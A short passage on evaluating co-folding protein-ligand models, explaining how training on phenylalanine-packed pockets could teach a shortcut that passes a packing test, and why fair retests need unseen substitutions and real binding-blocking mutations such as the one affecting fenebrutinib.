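Testers can build new artificial inputs that break the same mechanism in a different way. Suppose a developer trains a co-folding model on pockets packed with phenylalanine and rewards it for moving the ligand out. The model might learn another shortcut, that a cluster of phenylalanines means an empty pocket. It would then pass the packing test but could still leave a ligand in a pocket blocked by a single tryptophan. A fair retest would use replacements the model was not trained on and, where possible, real mutations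 that laboratories have shown to prevent binding, such as the one that stops fenebrutinib.
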